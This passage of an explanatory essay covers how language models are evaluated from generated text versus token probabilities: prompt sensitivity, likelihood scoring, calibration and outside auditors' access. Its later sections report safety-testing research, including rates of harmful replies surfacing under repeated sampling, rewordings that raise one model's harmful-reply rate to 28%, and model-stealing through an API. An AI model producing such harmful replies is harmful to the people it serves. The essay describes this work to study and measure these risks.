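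Each repeated run adds to the cost. A small laboratory can probably afford ten runs of GPQA-Diamond, which produce 1,980 replies, but long tasks are much more expensive. The Center for AI Safety set a limit of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5. At that limit, ten runs of all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $360,000, excluding payment for the human judges. Adding questions reduces both kinds of noise, but someone has to write and check them, and experts who can write good graduate-level questions are expensive.

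A badly chosen prompt can affect every question, so a larger test only measures the distorted score more precisely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena. Error bars that ignored the choice of prompt and grader model became less reliable as the data grew, because they shrank while the error from those choices stayed the same.

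Testing with several prompts doesn't require more replies than testing with one. With a budget of ten replies per question, a tester can run one prompt ten times or ten prompts once each. Both average out sampling noise, but only using ten prompts averages out the effect of wording. Running five prompts twice each would let the tester estimate both sources of variation. Messing found that planning how to divide the requests roughly halved the error in estimating MMLU scores at the same budget.

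Searching for one ideal prompt is less promising. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which scored answers by likelihood, different models shared the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. Letting each developer choose its own prompt also favors those who try the most prompts. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) proposes a measure of sensitivity to prompt format, but warns that people could use such measures to find prompts that inflate scores. It recommends testing several prompts and publishing them all.

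A company that will always use a model with one fixed prompt has less need to test several formats. Sclar and colleagues accept a single format in that case, provided it works well enough in the finished system. The company still needs enough questions and runs to measure how well that format works.

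## What probabilities show that text does not

More runs and more prompts make a generative score more precise, but each reply shows only one output from the model's distribution. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "B" a probability of 0.51 writes the same answer as one that gives it 0.99. Sampling a few dozen replies would reveal that difference, but measuring a probability of one in a million would take millions of replies. How much information a tester loses by working from text alone depends on what the tester wants to measure.

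### Base models and small models

A base model or a small model may have learned an answer but fail to state it in the form the prompt requires. Scoring answers by likelihood, rather than by generated text, partly avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. The two methods can therefore rank the same models differently, so it helps to consider what each measures before choosing a ranking.

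*DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports MMLU scores for two base models under two scoring methods. When a program picked the option to which the model gave the highest likelihood, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.2 points above Qwen-2.5-3B. When the models wrote out their reasoning and an answer, Qwen led by 2.9 points. Each score on a test of MMLU's size has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so OLMo's 0.2-point lead is effectively a tie, but Qwen's lead is clear.

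Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. They argue that a model that reads many questions followed by answers at this stage learns both facts and how to use them in an answer. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The two models also differ in size, Qwen's developers have not published its training data, and only the generative test gave the models room to reason. Qin and colleagues call neither method superior. Like Subramonian and colleagues, they recommend choosing the method that fits how people will use the model, and they advise reporting results from both methods for base models.

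Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared methods on a much larger scale. They tested 95 open-weight models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. Another model first turned each option into a statement. A question about photosynthesis, for instance, might become "Plants take in oxygen for photosynthesis" and "Plants take in carbon dioxide for photosynthesis". The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the tested model's choice. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

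exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

so a text with more probable tokens has a lower perplexity. The researchers also asked the original questions in the usual way and used text patterns to read the written answers.

Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size. Accuracy on the written answers was often lower for small models but rose steeply, and it overtook accuracy on the statements at a smaller size for instruction-tuned models than for base models. The smallest models' probabilities can therefore reveal knowledge that is missing from their written answers.

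For large models, the divergence between low statement scores and written answers seems to come mainly from removing the question and its list of options, not from reading probabilities instead of text. Bondielli and colleagues ran a control on 51 models in which the prompt listed all the options and the program then compared their likelihoods. Those scores rose with model size much as the written answers did. In the statement test, the two most probable statements also usually had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording could have decided which ranked first.

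Testers can also learn a lot about a base model from its text if the prompt suits the model. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where models had to supply facts from memory. The base version of Gemma 3 27B received several complete lines, such as one giving the area of Lake Victoria, followed by an unfinished line about another lake. The instruction-tuned version received its questions in a chat, with detailed instructions and solved examples. The table shows some of the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

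| Type of fact | Instruction-tuned, chat | Base, completing text |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 |
| Bordering countries | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 |

The base model's lead of 0.116 is not evidence for likelihood scoring, because both columns come from generated text. The chat format doesn't explain the lead. In a separate check on 100 areas, the tuned model's most frequent answer was right 59% of the time in a chat and 58% when it completed text, compared with 88% for the base model.

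Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model lost some facts. When they sampled 8 to 12 answers per wording, the base model gave the right area at least once for 95% of the questions, but the tuned model did so for only 69%. The probability of the correct answer would test this conclusion more directly. An answer with a probability of 5% is absent from 12 samples more often than not, so its absence doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. The size of the drop also depends on how developers tune the model. With Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, the tuned versions scored only 8 points below the base versions on the same areas.

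A tester who has only text can give base models unfinished patterns to complete and sample them repeatedly, and can give small tuned models solved examples. The lack of probabilities usually matters less for closed models, because outsiders rarely get access to the base versions.

### Progress that exact answers hide

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

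| Accuracy on each token (%) | Answers with all ten tokens right (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 90.4 |

A rise from 50% to 70% per token barely changes the exact-match score, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 25 points. Someone who follows only the exact-match score could think the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), when many researchers thought that some abilities appeared abruptly once models were large enough. The three rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, token by token, and the apparent jumps became gradual improvements.

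That rescoring used only the models' text, so partial credit is one substitute for probabilities. It works best when a nearly correct answer is a sign of progress, as with a sum that has one wrong digit. A larger test also helps, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will probably score zero on 100 questions but should get about ten right out of 10,000.

The smooth measure is sometimes less useful. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right. Smooth scores can also fail to show real jumps. In Hangya and colleagues' tests on school math, the likelihood score leveled off before the models became much better at writing solutions.

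Developers of closed models still rely on pretraining loss, a smooth measure that outsiders can't compute. It is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text, usually one kept out of its training data, and it equals the logarithm of perplexity. Because every token contributes to the average, the loss can change with improvements too small to affect the result of a pass-or-fail test.

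In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes using perplexity to compare models from different developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) calls the publication "great and rare transparency from OpenAI".

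*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 14% a year in the second.

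The cause of the change is less clear. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the recent fall came from OpenAI catching up, and the fall may not continue at the same speed.

Outsiders could not have made this record from text. They would have needed the private code, the base models and the probability of every token in the sample. A measure that all developers could share would also require a text that none of them had trained on, and it would have to be calculated per byte instead of per token because models split text into tokens differently.

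Pretraining loss also leaves out anything a model gains after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Tests of written answers capture that gain, so developers have good reason to use them alongside loss. Outsiders can usually use only the tests.

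### How confident a model is

A wrong answer does less harm if the user knows the model was unsure. Confidence has to be calibrated to be useful, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A tester can measure confidence from the log-probabilities, a confidence score in the model's reply, or how often repeated samples agree.

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses log-probabilities. The prompt asks for a rating, for example from 1 to 5, and the program reads the probability of each number. It then calculates the entropy,

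H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), with the sum running over the ratings s.

Suppose one model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four ratings 0.01, for an entropy of 0.22. Another model gives the five ratings probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. It also makes 4 the most probable, but its entropy is 1.54, close to the maximum of 1.61. With greedy decoding both would write "4", so a reader would see no difference. In Katz's tests, entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items than for easy ones.

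Token probabilities are a good measure of a model's confidence when each possible answer is a single token. For longer answers, probability spreads over different wordings, so a low probability for "whirlpool bath" may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the answer. A reasoning model may assign its final answer token a probability close to 1 because it has just written out its conclusion, even if it could easily have reached a different one.

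Asking a model to state its confidence requires no special access, but earlier research found that models were overconfident and mostly gave round numbers. Hsiao tested whether a better prompt could fix these problems when models act as graders, such as when judging whether a text is faithful to its source. The basic prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a guide to what the numbers meant. The improved prompt also warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing.

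In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faithful texts and accuracy on unfaithful texts. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. The first number in each cell is for the basic prompt and the second is for the improved one.

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 → 79.3 | 11.2 → 4.4 |
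| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 → 81.9 | 12.7 → 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 → 82.7 | 10.2 → 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 → 83.0 | 13.1 → 11.2 |

Calibration improved for all ten models in this test. The older models lost some accuracy with the longer prompt, while the newer ones mostly didn't.

Hsiao compared stated confidence with log-probabilities by having four GPT models rate summaries that experts had already rated. On the more subjective tasks, scores based on log-probabilities performed better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but scores based on stated confidence performed better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Agreement between the stated-confidence scores and the experts also rose steadily from one model to the next, while agreement for the log-probability scores went up and down.

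This result is encouraging for testers who have only text, but it covers one company's models and one kind of work. Hsiao left out tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The comparison measured agreement with experts, not calibration, and some of the advantage may come from having the model argue both sides first.

Khalil and Mourad used repeated sampling, which Hsiao didn't test, to decide when their base model should give no answer. They drew 64 to 256 samples per question and kept only answers that recurred often enough. For a person's city of death, at least 40% of 128 samples had to name the same city. Nearly 20% of the questions had no correct answer, often because the person was still alive. The system, which also checked separately whether people were alive, correctly gave no answer to 89% of those questions. When it gave no answer, it was right to do so 72% of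 the time.

Measuring agreement between samples lets a tester count different wordings of an answer together, which the probability of a single string does not. Agreement also reflects the whole reply, so if a reasoning model reaches the same result by several routes, that is some evidence for the result. However, the estimate is rough. With 64 samples, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

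Instruction tuning can make agreement across repeated calls misleading. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Three open-weight base models followed such instructions imperfectly, and their instruction-tuned versions did worse.

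Log-probabilities don't solve this problem, because the samples come from the same distribution. On some of these tasks, the logit of GPT-4o's preferred answer was more than 14 above the next, making the second answer over a million times less probable. Yet when Jang and colleagues asked the model to describe the 70–30 distribution in one reply, it gave the right numbers. It was also better at describing how the public had answered survey questions than at reproducing the answers one simulated person at a time. The share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey was 0.22 when the model described the results and 0.46 when it simulated individuals.

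These tasks call for a spread of answers instead of a fact, so their results are only indirect evidence about factual confidence. Still, the results show why a tuned model could repeat a wrong answer in every sample. They may also explain some of the missing answers in the tuned Gemma model's samples, but they don't explain why its most frequent answer was wrong more often.

A tester without log-probabilities can prompt the model for confidence estimates, check them on questions with known answers, and then see whether repeated samples agree. Confidence seems easier to replace than the other information that text leaves out, at least with recent models.

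### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

If a model produces a harmful reply to a given prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 10,000 harmless replies, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The tester would need about three million harmless replies to rule out a rate above one in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a million such prompts a day would still produce about one harmful reply a day.

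Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much evaluators can miss when they read only a single reply. They gave five instruction-tuned models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training, and a grader model judged the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply (%) | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples (%) |
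|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Grader errors matter much more in a test like this. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. But OLMo's figure was only 17.9%, so the false-alarm rate on its replies can't have been more than about one in 50,000. If the rate was similar for Llama and Qwen, false alarms can't explain most of their results.

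Angell and colleagues then estimated the rates with far fewer samples, using a method called importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which made harmful replies more common. They sampled k replies from the copy and corrected for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the grader labels reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original model than under the copy. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

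The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. But Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples, which is too few to confirm estimates of much lower rates. The method also needs the model's weights and a reliable grader, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before replying.

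An accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. A safety test therefore has to cover rare prompts as well as rare replies.

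In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. For each prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful output and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst case among many more prompts.

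When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model but misses responses that give the same information in other words. The forecasts also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as those sampled, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would break that assumption.

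Jones and colleagues could read Claude's probabilities because most of them worked at Anthropic. Outside testers can't do this through the API. They also tried a version that needs only text, in which they drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku for 10,000 prompts and counted how often the harmful information appeared. Forecasts based on these counts were still fairly accurate. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any prompt would produce the information more than half the time. This is probably the best substitute for probabilities here, but it took at least a million replies.

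Some methods need more access than log-probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, estimates how often a particular token will be a model's most probable next token across a large set of inputs. They point out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both would almost always give a count of zero. One alternative is to use the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies rates from one in a billion to one in 100,000 and warns that the existing method of this kind can be biased when the activations aren't normally distributed. This work covers only single tokens under greedy decoding, so it is far from measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

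Testers who have only text can also search for prompts that trigger the behavior. One success proves that the behavior is possible, but the search doesn't show how often it occurs in real use, because it can find prompts that no real user would send and miss others that users would.

### Giving outside evaluators more than text

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read replies. Even partial access to a model's internals, such as its token probabilities, allows more tests. With the weights, auditors can also study the model's activations, search for harmful prompts more efficiently, and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. The paper also calls for auditors to have information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

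Probabilities can also help show where a model came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for developers who suspect that someone else's product uses their model. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If the suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples that came later in the original model's training, it probably derives from that model. The paper applies the test to more than 40 models derived from known originals. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of showing such a strong pattern.

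Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed versions that use only text the suspect model has written, but these required either much more text or much more computing than using probabilities. One needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed as few as several hundred, but the developer had to repeat the last part of the original training with the examples in a different order.

Providers have reasons to withhold this information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API access to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 each. A competitor can also use probabilities to train a copy. Even summary figures can be sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Weights are more sensitive than either, because anyone who steals them can run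 the model without the provider's safeguards.

These are good reasons not to give every customer full probabilities, but they are weaker when the recipients are a few vetted evaluators. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a secure interface or at the developer's site, under legal agreements. For many tests, an evaluator wouldn't need the weights. A provider could accept a prompt and a fixed answer and return only the answer's total log-probability. That would be enough for likelihood scoring and for most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, and would probably reveal less than returning the probabilities of many alternatives at every token. Angell and colleagues' current method needs the weights, but they suggest developing a version that uses only prefilled replies and output probabilities.

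The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) partly provides for this kind of access. Developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access, including to logits, activations and gradients where appropriate. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

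The code leaves much of the decision to the developer, since "where appropriate" doesn't guarantee that any particular evaluator will get logits. For research after a model's release, developers should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with fewer safeguards, but the code doesn't specifically require token probabilities. The code also concerns large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It would not give a university group that wants to compare closed models on MMLU by likelihood any right to the probabilities it needs.
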